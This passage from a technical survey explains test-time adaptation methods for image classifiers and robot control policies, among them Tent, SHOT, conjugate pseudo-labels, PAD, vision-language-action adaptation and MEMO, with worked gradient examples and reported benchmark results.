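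Large-scale pretraining also removes the benefit. A model pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images had an error of 51.7% with its stored statistics and 51.6% with new ones. For a larger version, the new statistics raised the error from 45.7% to 47.3%. Nado and colleagues saw a similar loss with a model pretrained on 300 million images. They suspect that the pretraining data overlapped with the test data in the way *LAION-C* later found for web images, which would make the stored statistics better than any estimate from one test batch.

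### Tent

Wang and colleagues' Tent adds a learning objective to test-time normalisation. The name is short for "test entropy", and the loss is the entropy of the model's predictions, H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c. They based this choice on experiments with corrupted CIFAR-100 images, where predictions with lower entropy were more often correct and stronger corruption raised both the entropy and the true loss. Minimising entropy also requires no artificial task, such as predicting rotations or masked patches, and no second branch in the network.

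Tent freezes every weight except the scale γ and the shift β of each channel in the normalisation layers. It discards the stored means and deviations. For each batch:

1. The images pass through the network, and each normalisation layer computes its mean and deviation from the batch.
2. The model outputs its predictions.
3. The gradient of the average entropy of those predictions updates γ and β.
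4. The next batch passes through the network with the new values.

Because the update comes after the prediction, a batch benefits only from the batches before it. Running the images through the model a second time lets them benefit from their own update, but takes more computation. Wang and colleagues used batches of 64 images and a learning rate of 0.00025 on ImageNet, and batches of 128 and a rate of 0.001 on the smaller datasets.

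Restricting the updates to γ and β is essential because the weights are all that remains of the source data in this setting, and large changes to them destroy what the model learned. When Wang and colleagues updated all the weights to minimise entropy, the model never did better than without adaptation. Updating only the last layer improved performance at first and then made it worse.

For a single image, the easiest way to lower the entropy is to give all the probability to the class that is already ahead, which cannot change the answer. Using a batch makes this harder because all the images have to share the same scales and shifts.

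### What one entropy step does

The gradient shows why sharing is so important. Take a model with two classes, cat and dog, and write z for its logit, the raw score for "dog" minus the raw score for "cat". The probability of "dog" is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The derivative of the entropy with respect to p is log((1 − p)/p), which equals −z, and the derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Therefore

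dH/dz = −z p(1 − p)

A gradient step that reduces the entropy raises z if it is positive and lowers it if it is negative, so the model becomes more confident in whichever class it already favours. The entropy is 0.611 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) at p = 0.7 and 0.325 at p = 0.9. Moving from the first to the second lowers the loss by the same amount whether the picture shows a dog or a cat.

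Errors can still disappear because all the images in a batch affect the same parameters. Suppose positive logits mean dog, and a batch contains two cats with logits of −1.5 and 0.3 and two dogs with logits of 4 and 5, so the model mistakes the second cat for a dog. Adaptation changes only a shift b, which is added to all four logits. Each image pushes b towards its own prediction with a strength of |z| p(1 − p), where z is its logit and p is the predicted probability of dog. The first cat pushes down with 0.22, while the second cat pushes up with 0.07 and the dogs with 0.07 and 0.03, so b falls. Once the second cat's logit drops below zero, it pushes down too. The shift settles near −1.9, where the logits are about −3.4, −1.6, 2.1 and 3.1, and the model classifies all four images correctly.

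Suppose the distribution shift had raised every logit by another 2, to 0.5, 2.3, 6 and 7. All four images now push b upwards. The entropy falls steadily as the model becomes more confident in misclassifying both cats as dogs. Such updates can end in collapse if they continue for long enough.

Tent therefore assumes that confident predictions are usually right, so that correctly classified images outweigh misclassified ones. It also assumes that the classes form separate clusters, with a gap into which the boundary can move. Much of domain adaptation relied on this second assumption, called low-density separation. Niu and colleagues add that the model has to stay reasonably *calibrated* on the new data. A calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident.

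### What Tent achieved in 2021

The table gives the error rates that Wang and colleagues reported. The CIFAR figures are for the highest severity. In all of these tests the model adapted to the test images before classifying those same images, which is an easier test than predicting as the images arrive.

| Test | No adaptation | Test statistics only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 40.8% | 17.3% | 14.3% |
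| CIFAR-100-C | 67.2% | 42.6% | 37.3% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 18.2% | 15.7% | 10.0% |
| SVHN → MNIST-M | 39.7% | 39.7% | 37.0% |

On CIFAR-10-C, the new normalisation statistics account for 23.5 points of the 26.5-point drop in error, and minimising entropy accounts for the other three. In the same comparison, test-time training with rotation had an error of 17.5% and UDA-SS 16.7%, although both used source data.

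On ImageNet-C, Tent predicted online, one batch after another, and its error averaged 44.0% over all five severities. Normalising with test statistics alone gave 49.9%. Training on adversarially chosen noise, the best earlier method that used only ImageNet data, gave 50.2%. Adapting first and predicting afterwards lowered Tent's error to 42.3%. On street scenes, Tent raised the pixel-labelling score of a network trained on a computer game from 28.8 to 35.8.

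Tent's gains depended on the shift. A model trained on MNIST misclassified 71.3% of the house numbers in SVHN, and Tent raised this error to 79.8%. More than two thirds of the predictions it reinforced were wrong from the start, so the first assumption failed. UDA-SS had reached an error of 38.7%. Tent brought no improvement on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which have subtle natural shifts.

Even on corrupted images, lower entropy is only a rough guide to lower loss. Across the 75 test sets of CIFAR-100-C, the rank correlation between the change in entropy and the change in the true loss was only 0.22. Both fell on most test sets, but the size of the drop in entropy poorly predicted the size of the drop in loss.

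Wang and colleagues also compared the network's features before and after adaptation. Updating the normalisation statistics made the features of noisy images more like those of clean ones. Tent moved them further from the clean features, but closer to those of a network adapted with the true labels. The entropy step therefore rearranges the features to suit the classification task, rather than only undoing the corruption.

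### SHOT: a frozen classifier and a spread of predictions

A few months before Tent, *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* introduced SHOT (source hypothesis transfer). SHOT divides the network into a feature extractor and a final classifier, the "hypothesis". It freezes the classifier, which Tent barely changes, because the classifier's weights record where each class lay among the source features. It then trains nearly all of the feature extractor to give target images features that match those positions.

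With that many free weights, entropy alone would be dangerous, so SHOT adds a second term. Let p̄ be the average prediction over the target images. The loss is

average entropy + Σ_c p̄_c log p̄_c

A model that is certain every image shows a cat has an average entropy of 0 and an average prediction of (1, 0), so its second term is 0 too. A model that is just as certain but classifies half of the images as cats and half as dogs has an average prediction of (0.5, 0.5). Its second term is −0.69, so its loss is lower. Minimising this loss is called *information maximisation*, and it favours predictions that are certain for each image but vary across images.

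An image can still end up in the wrong class. If the probabilities over five classes are 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the second class is correct, lowering the entropy tends to strengthen the first. SHOT counters this with pseudo-labels that use the structure of the whole target set:

1. It computes a centre for each class, averaging the features of all target images weighted by their probability for that class.
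2. It gives each image the label of the nearest centre.
3. It computes the centres again from these labels and reassigns the images once more.
4. It trains on the resulting labels, alongside the two other terms, and repeats the labelling after every pass through the data.

The image in the example can now receive the second label if its features lie among those of the second class.

The researchers removed one component at a time to see how much each contributes. Office-Home contains 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles, such as clip art and product photographs.

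| Training signal on the target | Office-Home accuracy | VisDA-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (source model) | 60.2% | 46.6% |
| Entropy | 55.5% | 63.3% |
| Entropy and variety | 70.5% | 80.4% |
| Entropy, variety and pseudo-labels | 71.8% | 82.9% |

On Office-Home, entropy alone scored nearly 5 points below no adaptation, and adding the variety term raised the score to 10 points above it. But the variety term is lowest when the predictions are spread evenly over the classes, so, like feature alignment, it can cause errors when the classes are not equally common.

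SHOT makes up to 15 passes over the target set before predicting, and its researchers trained the source model with slightly softened labels and other adjustments to help it adapt. The extra work helps on large shifts. Tent reduced the VisDA-C error of a ResNet-50 from 56.1% to 45.6%, and to 39.6% when Wang and colleagues followed SHOT in updating everything except the final classifier.

### How hard each loss pushes

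Rusak and colleagues treat entropy minimisation as one member of a family of self-training methods. In this family a *teacher* network labels the target images and a *student* network trains on the labels. The versions differ in the labels and the loss:

- Hard pseudo-labels use the teacher's top class i, and the loss is −log p_i, where p_i is the student's probability for that class.
- Soft pseudo-labels use all of the teacher's probabilities as the target.
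- Entropy minimisation is the soft version in which teacher and student are always the same network.
- Robust pseudo-labels use the teacher's top class with the loss (1 − p_i^q)/q, where q lies between 0 and 1.

The robust loss approaches the ordinary one as q goes to 0. For larger q, its gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by p_i^q, so a label to which the student assigns low probability has less influence. This is useful because some of the teacher's labels will be wrong.

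In the two-class model, images whose gradient with respect to the logit is larger in magnitude have more influence on the update. The table is for the case where the teacher and student agree and q = 0.8.

| Probability of the leading class | Hard pseudo-label | Robust pseudo-label | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
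| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Hard pseudo-labels produce the largest gradients on images the model is undecided about, where the label is little better than a random guess. Practitioners therefore often leave out images below a confidence threshold, though this discards data. Entropy produces almost no gradient on undecided images and its largest gradient at a probability of about 0.82, so it depends much more on confident predictions being right. At probabilities in the middle of the range, the gradient of the robust loss falls between the other two.

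Rusak and colleagues found that robust pseudo-labels consistently beat entropy minimisation on ImageNet-scale data. In most experiments they changed only the scales and shifts, as Tent does, which worked better for large models than changing all the parameters. Their best model reached a mean corruption error of 22.0% on ImageNet-C and errors of 17.4% on ImageNet-R and 14.8% on ImageNet-A. Its error on clean images was only 11.6%, so much of this performance comes from its pretraining. Self-training improved models regardless of how they had been pretrained, including kinds of model that new normalisation statistics had not helped. It also improved models that had already gone through unsupervised domain adaptation.

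These methods make a few passes over the target data. Rusak and colleagues assume that the shift is fixed, such as new lighting on a production line.

### Deriving the test loss from the training loss

Earlier methods had used losses based on entropy, hard labels or robust labels. Goyal, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Test Time Adaptation via Conjugate Pseudo-labels*, used meta-learning to search a wide class of functions for the loss that made test-time adaptation work best. They found a function very close to the entropy of the softmax probabilities, with the scores first divided by a constant, the *temperature*. A temperature of 2 turns a two-class prediction of 90% into 75%, which makes an overconfident model less confident.

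Their explanation starts from the form that many training losses share:

L(h, y) = f(h) − yᵀh

where h holds the model's raw scores, y is the label, and f is some function of the scores alone. Where this loss is at its minimum for an input, its gradient with respect to h is zero, so y = ∇f(h). The right-hand side contains no label, so a program can compute it for a test input. Goyal and colleagues use it as the pseudo-label, and the test loss becomes

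f(h) − ∇f(h)ᵀh

The name *conjugate pseudo-label* comes from the conjugate function of convex analysis, which arises from the same minimisation.

For the usual classification loss, f(h) is the logarithm of Σ exp(h_c), and its gradient is the vector of softmax probabilities p. Since log p_c = h_c − f(h), the test loss is −Σ p_c log p_c, the entropy. Tent therefore already used the matching loss for models trained in the standard way. But if a two-class model learned to output −1 or +1 by minimising the squared error, then f(h) = ½h², the pseudo-label is the output h itself, and the test loss is −½h². Applying Tent to such a model would require converting its outputs into probabilities that its training never used.

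A user therefore needs to know the training loss but not the training data. The derivation also assumes that the scores are close to the optimum for the true label. This is true on the source data after good training but may not be on the target data, so the conjugate label is no more reliable than the model's own predictions.

Wang and Wibisono (2022), in *Towards Understanding GD with Hard and Conjugate Pseudo-labels for Test-Time Adaptation*, proved when the method succeeds. They assume two equally common classes, whose inputs form round clusters centred at μ and −μ with standard deviation σ in every direction, and a linear classifier with weights w that predicts the sign of wᵀx. The best classifier points in the direction of μ. With the loss −½(wᵀx)² and step size η, an average step multiplies the component of w along μ by 1 + η(‖μ‖² + σ²) and every perpendicular component by 1 + ησ².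 The first factor is larger, so w turns towards μ.

Let μ have length 2, with σ = 1 and η = 0.1, so the factors are 1.5 and 1.1. If w starts with a component of 0.2 along μ and 1 across it, the classifier misclassifies 35% of inputs. After ten steps the ratio of the two components is 4.4 to 1 and the error is 2.6%, close to the best possible classifier's 2.3%. If the component along μ starts at −0.2 instead, the initial error is 65%, and the same ten steps turn w towards −μ and raise the error to 97%. Wang and Wibisono therefore have to assume that the source model does better than chance on the target. As in the impossibility theorems, the unlabelled clusters show where the boundary should run but not which class is on each side.

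With the squared loss, hard pseudo-labels do not reach the best direction. The target for each output is exactly −1 or +1, so w stops growing along μ once the outputs reach those values, and without noise its perpendicular component never changes. With the logistic and exponential losses, which have no such ceiling, both kinds of label reach the best direction, but slowly. The theorem doesn't extend to harder cases. The MNIST model that Tent made worse had been right on 28.7% of the house numbers, well above the 10% expected from random guessing.

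Wang and Wibisono report that Goyal and colleagues also found conjugate labels better than hard and robust ones on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and other benchmarks. Rusak and colleagues had ranked robust labels above entropy, which is the conjugate choice for a standard model. The temperature may explain part of the difference, since it changes how much confident predictions count.

### A comparison from 2026

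Newer methods mostly keep entropy as the loss but select which images contribute to it. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen Phuong, Nguyen The Minh and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them with Tent. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, whereas Tent's 2021 figure was an average over all five severity levels. ViT-Base, a vision transformer with layer normalisation, and the ResNet-50 with group normalisation do not use batch statistics, so Tent could change only their scales and shifts.

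| Method | ViT-Base | ResNet-50, group normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 39.8% | 31.4% |
| Tent | 53.0% | 20.9% |
| EATA | 62.4% | 45.4% |
| DeYO | 58.6% | 33.8% |
| DualTTA | 63.0% | 41.8% |

Tent still raises the transformer's accuracy by 13 points but lowers the ResNet's by more than 10. In fog, the ResNet's accuracy falls from 34.0% to 1.3%.

EATA uses only images with low entropy and skips redundant ones. DeYO also cuts each image into patches and shuffles them, which destroys the shape of an object but keeps its texture. If the prediction barely changes, it probably did not depend on the object, and DeYO leaves the image out. DualTTA, proposed by Nguyen Phuong and colleagues, adds a second test that slightly alters the mean and deviation of the image's features, which should not affect the class. It treats a prediction as probably correct if it survives this change but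 not the shuffling, and lowers its entropy. If the pattern is reversed, it raises the entropy so that the model becomes less sure of probable mistakes.

Nguyen Phuong and colleagues also checked the assumption that confident predictions are usually right. DeYO selected about 14% of the images in ImageNet-C, and only 60% to 70% of its predictions on those images were correct. The misclassified images, about a third of those selected, pushed the model towards wrong answers even after two filters. On images with impulse noise, DualTTA's own "probably correct" group was right 71% of the time.

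Confidence is least reliable when a model has learned a shortcut. In ColoredMNIST, a digit's colour correlates with its label in the training data but not in the test data. A model that relies on colour is confident and wrong, and Tent reduced its accuracy from 63.5% to 56.5%. For the worst-affected combination of digit and colour, accuracy fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. DeYO's shuffling test, which checks whether predictions depend on shape, raised average accuracy to 78.0%, and DualTTA raised it to 82.1%.

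## From 2020: adapting a control policy without rewards

Tent and its relatives adapt classifiers, whose predictions don't affect the next image, whereas a robot's movements change what its camera sees next. A *policy* maps each observation to an action. *Reinforcement learning* gives each step a numerical score, called a *reward*, and trains the policy to maximize the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode.

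The reward is usually unavailable after training. In a simulator, a programmer can compute it from exact internal values, such as the distance between a gripper and its target. A real robot with only a camera has no access to these values, and measuring them can take a lot of engineering.

A common response is *domain randomisation*, which trains one policy in many simulated environments with random colours, textures or friction, in the hope that one of them resembles the real environment. The designer has to guess what will change and by how much. Too little randomisation misses the real change, and too much requires a larger model and more training (Hansen, Jangir and colleagues, *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, 2020). The designer also has to simulate each change accurately and cover combinations of changes (Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues, *Efficient Test-Time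 Adaptation For Robot Policies*, 2026).

### Predicting the action between two observations

Hansen and colleagues' method, policy adaptation during deployment (PAD), carries test-time training over to control. A shared encoder π_e turns observations into features, a control head chooses actions, and a second head π_s performs *inverse dynamics*: from the features of two consecutive observations, it predicts the action the agent took between them. For continuous actions, the loss is the squared error

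L = ‖a_t − π_s(π_e(s_t), π_e(s_{t+1}))‖²

where s_t is the observation and a_t the action at time t. The agent knows what it did, so every step supplies a free label.

During training, the network minimises the reinforcement learning loss plus α times L. After deployment, it minimises only L. At each time step, the agent takes one gradient step on the encoder and the inverse-dynamics head, then chooses its next action with the updated encoder and the unchanged control head. The updates accumulate until the episode ends. The only augmentation is a random crop, applied identically to all the frames in one input.

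Suppose an arm moves along a line, the encoder outputs its position, and the second head predicts the action by subtracting the earlier position from the later one. New lighting halves the encoder's output. The action +1 moves the arm from 2 to 3, but the encoder outputs 1 and 1.5, so the head predicts 0.5 and the loss is 0.25. Raising the encoder's scale lowers the loss and gives the control head correct positions again.

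Predicting the next features from the current features and the action would also need no labels, but it has a trivial solution. If the encoder maps every observation to zero and the head predicts zero, the loss is perfect but the features are useless. Constant features don't solve inverse dynamics, because the head gets the same input after every movement and can give only one answer. If half the actions are +1 and half are −1, the best single answer is 0, and the loss is 1. Predicting the next image's pixels would also rule out the trivial solution, but Hansen and colleagues consider that task extremely hard.

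### Simulated tasks, a maze and a real arm

Hansen and colleagues trained agents from images alone on nine simulated control tasks, then tested them with randomly changed colours. The table gives the average return over ten random seeds. The domain-randomised agent trained on 100 colour settings from a narrower range than in the test, because training on the full range did not converge.

| Task | Plain agent | Domain randomisation | Inverse-dynamics head, no adaptation | PAD |
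|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 414 | 594 | 406 | 468 |
| Walker, stand | 719 | 715 | 743 | 797 |
| Cartpole, swing up | 592 | 647 | 585 | 630 |
| Cartpole, balance | 857 | 867 | 835 | 848 |
| Ball in cup, catch | 411 | 470 | 471 | 563 |
| Finger, spin | 626 | 465 | 757 | 803 |
| Finger, turn | 270 | 167 | 283 | 304 |
| Cheetah, run | 154 | 145 | 121 | 159 |
| Reacher | 163 | 105 | 201 | 214 |

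PAD beat the same network without adaptation on all nine tasks, the plain agent on eight (all except cartpole balance), and domain randomisation on six. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. On walker walk, for example, the standard deviation was 74 for the plain agent and 47 for PAD. The consistency across tasks is therefore better evidence than the result on any single task.

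The gains were larger in longer episodes. When episodes were ten times as long, adaptation raised the walker-walk return from 3,830 to 5,505, a gain of 44% compared with 15% at normal length. It raised the return on six of the seven tasks in that test and lowered it by about 1% on the seventh. When Hansen and colleagues discarded each update after one time step, PAD beat the unadapted network on only five of the nine tasks.

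The second environment was a maze with new textures or lighting, where the agent chose from a few discrete actions. Adapting with inverse dynamics lowered the return in all four test mazes, for example from 239 to −460 under new lighting. Rotation prediction raised the return in all four, for example from −84 to 312 under new lighting. Hansen and colleagues suggest that rotation prediction suits tasks that require understanding a scene, and inverse dynamics suits motor control. They also note that inverse dynamics is easier when there are few possible actions. Someone therefore has to choose the self-supervised task in advance, using knowledge of the main task.

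They also trained policies in simulation and ran them on a real robot arm, which had to push a cube to a red disc. With a patterned cloth on the table, which also increased friction, PAD succeeded in 88% of 25 attempts, compared with 64% for the same network without adaptation and 64% for domain randomisation. Under moving disco lights, PAD succeeded in 84% of attempts, the network without adaptation in 72%, and domain randomisation in 68%.

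### Matching the features the agent already knows

Inverse dynamics can miss errors. In the arm example, suppose a moved camera adds 3 to every position. The differences between positions are still correct, so the loss stays at zero even though the control head receives the wrong positions.

Yoneda, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Through Inference*, therefore compare the features themselves with those from training:

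1. A policy that acts at random collects observations in both the training environment and the new one.
2. Two networks learn to predict the next features and the action from the training environment's features. They then stay frozen.
3. The encoder trains against a domain classifier, as in DANN, until its features for the new environment resemble stored features from the training environment. The encoder also lowers the error of the two frozen networks on the new data.
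4. The original control policy acts on the adapted encoder's features.

Random exploration matters because alignment assumes that the agent encounters similar situations in both environments. If the data came from a failing policy that stayed at the edge of the table, alignment would give those images the features of ordinary positions, much as DANN misaligns classes when their proportions differ between domains. The method also assumes that only the appearance of the environment has changed. Because it collects its data before the policy is deployed, it is closer to source-free adaptation than to adapting at each step.

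Invariance through Inference reached an average return of 425 across nine simulated tasks with a heavily changed background, compared with 279 for PAD and 213 without adaptation. The average in the original environment was 835. With a changed camera position, Invariance through Inference reached 412, compared with 326 for PAD and 319 without adaptation. On a real robot arm that had to reach a disc, it raised the success rate from 15% to 90%, measured over 20 attempts. Without adaptation, the policy kept moving the gripper to the edge of the table wherever the target was.

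When Yoneda and colleagues removed the two dynamics networks, the results hardly changed. When they removed the domain classifier and kept the dynamics networks, the average return under new backgrounds fell to 176, below the unadapted policy's 228 in that test. The frozen networks gave poor guidance on features very different from those they were trained on.

### Learned substitutes for the reward

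Wang, Fang and Hager (2024), in *Adapting Image-based RL Policies via Predicted Rewards*, relax the no-reward condition. During training, when true rewards are available, they also train a network to predict the reward from an image and an action. They then freeze this network, run the policy in the new environment and continue reinforcement learning on the predicted rewards. The method needs no measured rewards in the new environment, but it still optimises an estimate of the task's reward, which replaces the true reward much as pseudo-labels replace true labels in classification.

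The estimate can be useful even if it is inaccurate. If the true rewards of two actions are 0.2 and 0.8 and the network predicts 0.15 and 0.45, the second action still looks better. More generally, replacing each reward r by kr + b, with k positive, doesn't change the best policy when all episodes have the same length. In one task, Wang, Fang and Hager found that a changed background altered the predictions in roughly this way, with some added error.

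They tested six control tasks with easy and hard video backgrounds. Their method was the best in 10 of the 12 cases, and on cartpole balance with hard backgrounds it raised the return from 303 to 860. On walker run with hard backgrounds it lowered the return from 171 to 154, probably because the predicted rewards were too inaccurate. The agent has to fine-tune for 10,000 to 50,000 steps in the new environment before it can perform well.

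TEMPO, a method for walking robots by Alfarra and colleagues, uses a different substitute, the *critic*. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train this network alongside the policy to estimate the future return of an action, and developers usually discard it afterwards. TEMPO freezes the critic and updates the policy to choose actions that the critic rates highly. The critic can be overconfident in unfamiliar conditions, so TEMPO also favours actions for which the critic predicts a wider distribution of returns. It keeps a small memory of the observations with the lowest predicted returns and trains mostly on those. TEMPO improved the performance of a real four-legged robot with a 2 or 3 kilogram weight on one calf, with the adaptation running on the robot's own hardware.

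Entropy can also be the objective, as in Tent. *Test-time Adapted Reinforcement Learning with Action Entropy Regularization* (2025) lowers the entropy of a policy's actions, changes only the normalisation layers, and penalises distance from the original policy. It raised the return by 13.6% on one simulated hopping task. For normally distributed continuous actions, the entropy is ½ ln(2πeσ²), which depends on the spread σ but not on the mean. The loss therefore does not directly depend on which action is better, and the mean action changes only because it shares layers with σ.

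### Errors that feed themselves

A classifier with a 1% error rate gets about one image in 100 wrong. If a policy has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step and can't recover, it spends an average of 37 of its first 100 steps off course. Policies can often recover in practice, but their mistakes still tend to accumulate.

Adaptation adds a second feedback loop. A bad update changes the robot's actions, which change the observations used for the next update. For example, an arm that drifts to the edge of the table then adapts to images of the edge. Consecutive observations are also very similar, so they cover only a small part of the new conditions. Alfarra and colleagues give this similarity as one reason Tent was ineffective on their walking robots.

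Later tests of PAD were less favourable than the first. Wang, Fang and Hager added it to a policy already trained with strong data augmentation. Across their 12 cases, PAD changed the return of the same network by between −15 and +24. On the real arm, it succeeded in 48% of attempts, against 52% for the augmented policy alone. They argue that inverse dynamics is too indirect a signal for the task.

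In a Duke University master's thesis, *Extending Test-Time Domain Adaptation to Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, Oswald (2025) found a significant risk that a policy overfits the self-supervised task at test time, which severely degrades control. The risk was greatest when the policy adapted to several environments in sequence. Hansen and colleagues had seen no such decline in long episodes, but each episode had only one kind of change. The difference fits the gradient condition from test-time training, since nothing guarantees that gradient steps on the self-supervised task stay compatible with the control task as the environment changes.

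### Vision-language-action models

By 2026, much of this research started from *vision-language-action models*, large pretrained networks that map camera images and a written instruction to a short sequence of robot movements. Some methods adapt these models with feedback on task progress, which is a form of reward, while others use only what the robot can observe.

*TTT-VLA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a *latent prompt*, a block of learned numbers that the model receives along with the instruction. During training, the prompt also helps to predict the position of the robot's hand and the state of its gripper, which the robot can measure itself. At test time, the method collects data in the new environment and updates only the prompt, by training it on this prediction task.

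On four simulated tasks, the original model succeeded in 51.1% of attempts, the version trained with the prompt in 63.5%, and the adapted version in 67.4%. About three quarters of the total gain came from the extra training. Adaptation mostly corrected a few decisions. For instance, after grasping a carrot, the unadapted model kept pushing down against the table, while the adapted one lifted its arm. The updates took 500 steps on stored data. Updating after each new observation was unstable and tended to make the prompt collapse.

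*VANE* (Ji, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tries to break the loop between updates and data. Its model predicts the features that a separate frozen network computes from a later camera image, so it can't succeed by mapping everything to zero. When the model's attention shifts abruptly, as it does when the gripper touches an object, the method updates a copy of the prompts while the old prompts keep controlling the robot. It compares the two on the next few observations and adopts the copy only if it predicts better. The old prompts therefore generate the data used to test the new ones.

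One version of the model succeeded 67.5% of the time without adaptation, 67.3% when the method adopted every proposed update, and 69.0% when it used the check. Across four versions, the gains on this robot were 0.5 to 1.6 points. On a second simulated robot, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 1.1. A check on predictions can reject some bad updates, but better predictions don't always lead to better actions.

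### Changes that the camera does not show

These models work much better with new appearances than with new physics. *RoboTwin-Phys* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 50 simulated two-armed tasks. Changes in appearance and layout lowered success rates by at most 6 points, to between 77% and 93%. Adding random variation in properties such as mass, friction and joint damping lowered them to between 32% and 44%. That variation also included camera position and table height, so physics may not account for the whole drop.

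An iron block painted to look like wood produces the same image as a wooden block but needs a harder push. When the input is a single image, this is concept shift, which unlabelled inputs cannot reveal. A robot can detect the difference only by acting and observing the result.

Different changes can still produce the same loss. If the arm in the earlier example has a motor at half strength, the action +1 moves it by 0.5, and the inverse-dynamics loss is 0.25, the same as under the new lighting. PAD would then double every position, although the encoder was correct. But Hansen and colleagues found that PAD raised success from 48% to 76% on a simulated pushing task with several physical changes at once, so the update can sometimes compensate for such changes.

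Newer methods avoid this confusion by measuring motion with the robot's joint sensors, which lighting does not affect. In *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors*, Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026) compare each commanded movement with the actual one and train small adapters to correct the difference. For example, if the model commands 1.0 and the arm moves 0.7, the new training target is 1.3. The method measures each error from the latest command, so full updates would keep raising the target even after the arm moved correctly. A very low learning rate and a penalty on changes to the adapters are therefore important.

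The method raised average success from 43% to 76% on a new real arm and from 43% to 74% on a year-old one, over four tasks with 25 attempts each. In simulations of worn and overloaded joints, the same base model improved only from 49.1% to 56.6%.

*Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the weights fixed and updates a small vector that describes the environment's physics. As in meta-tailoring, an inner loop reduces the error in predicting an action's effect, and an outer loop trains the policy to act well after that update.

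*RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2026) leaves the policy unchanged and corrects its commands. An inverse-dynamics model trained on the original robot infers which command would have produced the observed motion on that robot. If the robot received a command of 1.0 but moved as the original would have at 0.5, it may now be at half strength. For each direction of movement, the method weighs three explanations: nothing has changed, the robot scales and offsets every command, or its response depends on its state. An explanation gains weight only if it predicts new observations well.

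If the method assigns a probability of 1 to the robot being at half strength, it doubles the planned command. If it assigns equal probabilities to half strength and unchanged strength, the command with the lowest expected squared error is 1.2 times the planned one. Accounting for this uncertainty matters under random disturbances, where always using the second explanation lowered success from 58.9% to 50.9%, while weighing all three raised it to 62.8%.

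RoboAda raised average success from 27.8% to 62.9% across five pretrained policies and 11 simulated physical changes. Zhang, Jin and colleagues also compared it with seven other adaptation methods on one of these policies. Under the physical changes, RoboAda reached 69.6% success and the best of the other methods reached 52.3%. On an unchanged robot, RoboAda left success at 95.0%, while that method lowered it to 81.3% and another lowered it to 47.5%. RoboAda depends on the original plan still being right, so it cannot help when the new physics requires a different plan, such as a new grip on a slippery object.

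## From 2021: adapting to one image through data augmentation

Tent and test-time normalisation work best with a batch of images that share one shift, but someone who photographs a single skin lesion has no such batch. The mean and deviation of one image are noisy, so Schneider and colleagues had to mix them with the stored ones. Lowering the entropy of a single prediction mostly raises the probability of the class the model already ranks highest. In *MEMO*, Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021) found that an entropy step on one image lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C only from 71.4%, with single-image statistics, to 70.4%. Their own method adapts the model using altered copies of the image.

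### Three uses of altered copies

The oldest use of altered copies is *test-time augmentation*, which runs the model on several crops or other variants of the test image and averages the predicted probabilities. It involves no learning and was already common when deep networks first succeeded on ImageNet.

Test-time training uses augmented copies of the test image as a batch for a self-supervised task, such as predicting how each copy was rotated. Contrastive tailoring also uses such copies, training the network to give them similar features. Neither loss depends on the model's class predictions.

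MEMO (marginal entropy minimisation with one test point) adapts a classifier to make its class predictions more confident and more consistent across augmented copies of the test image. It needs no extra network branch and no change to the original training, so it works with any classifier that outputs probabilities.

### Marginal entropy

For each test image, MEMO works as follows:

1. It draws B random alterations and applies them to the image.
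2. The model predicts class probabilities p_i for each copy, and the program averages them into p̄.
3. The model takes one gradient step on the entropy of p̄, changing all its parameters.
4. The updated model classifies the original image.
5. The program restores the original parameters.

Zhang and colleagues used 64 copies per image for most ImageNet models and 32 for the CIFAR-10 network. They made the copies with AugMix, which blends the results of several random operations such as rotating an image or reducing its number of colour levels. AugMix is designed to exclude operations similar to the corruptions in the benchmarks.

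The entropy of the averaged prediction is the *marginal entropy*. It differs from the average of the copies' entropies, which is what Tent would minimise if the copies formed its batch. Suppose the model predicts (0.9, 0.1) for one copy and (0.1, 0.9) for another. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.325 nats, so their average entropy is also 0.325. But the averaged prediction is (0.5, 0.5), whose entropy is 0.693, the highest possible for two classes. In general,

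H(p̄) = (1/B) Σ H(p_i) + (1/B) Σ KL(p_i ‖ p̄)

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far one distribution is from another. The second term is the penalty for disagreement, and in the example it is 0.368. If both copies had received (0.9, 0.1), it would be zero.

The gradient shows how this changes the update. For two classes, the derivative of the marginal entropy with respect to the logit of copy i is

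log((1 − p̄)/p̄) · p_i(1 − p_i)/B

where p_i is now the probability of "dog" for that copy. The first factor is the same for every copy, so the loss pushes all of them towards the class that leads on average. If three copies receive 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 for "dog", the average is 0.63 and the step raises all three. Under average entropy, the third copy would push towards "cat". A MEMO step can therefore correct the original image if the model misclassifies it but gets most of the copies right.

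A model that predicts "cat" with certainty for every input also has a marginal entropy of zero. As with the conservation laws in tailoring, a prediction can satisfy the constraint and still be wrong. Resetting the model after each image keeps a bad update from affecting later images. When Zhang and colleagues carried the updates forward in preliminary experiments, the model tended to collapse.

### What MEMO gained

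The table gives results for a standard ResNet-50 and for RVT, a small vision transformer designed for robustness. The ImageNet-C columns give mean corruption error, and the others give plain error. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Images needed | ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | ResNet-50, ImageNet-R | RVT, ImageNet-C | RVT, ImageNet-R | RVT, ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
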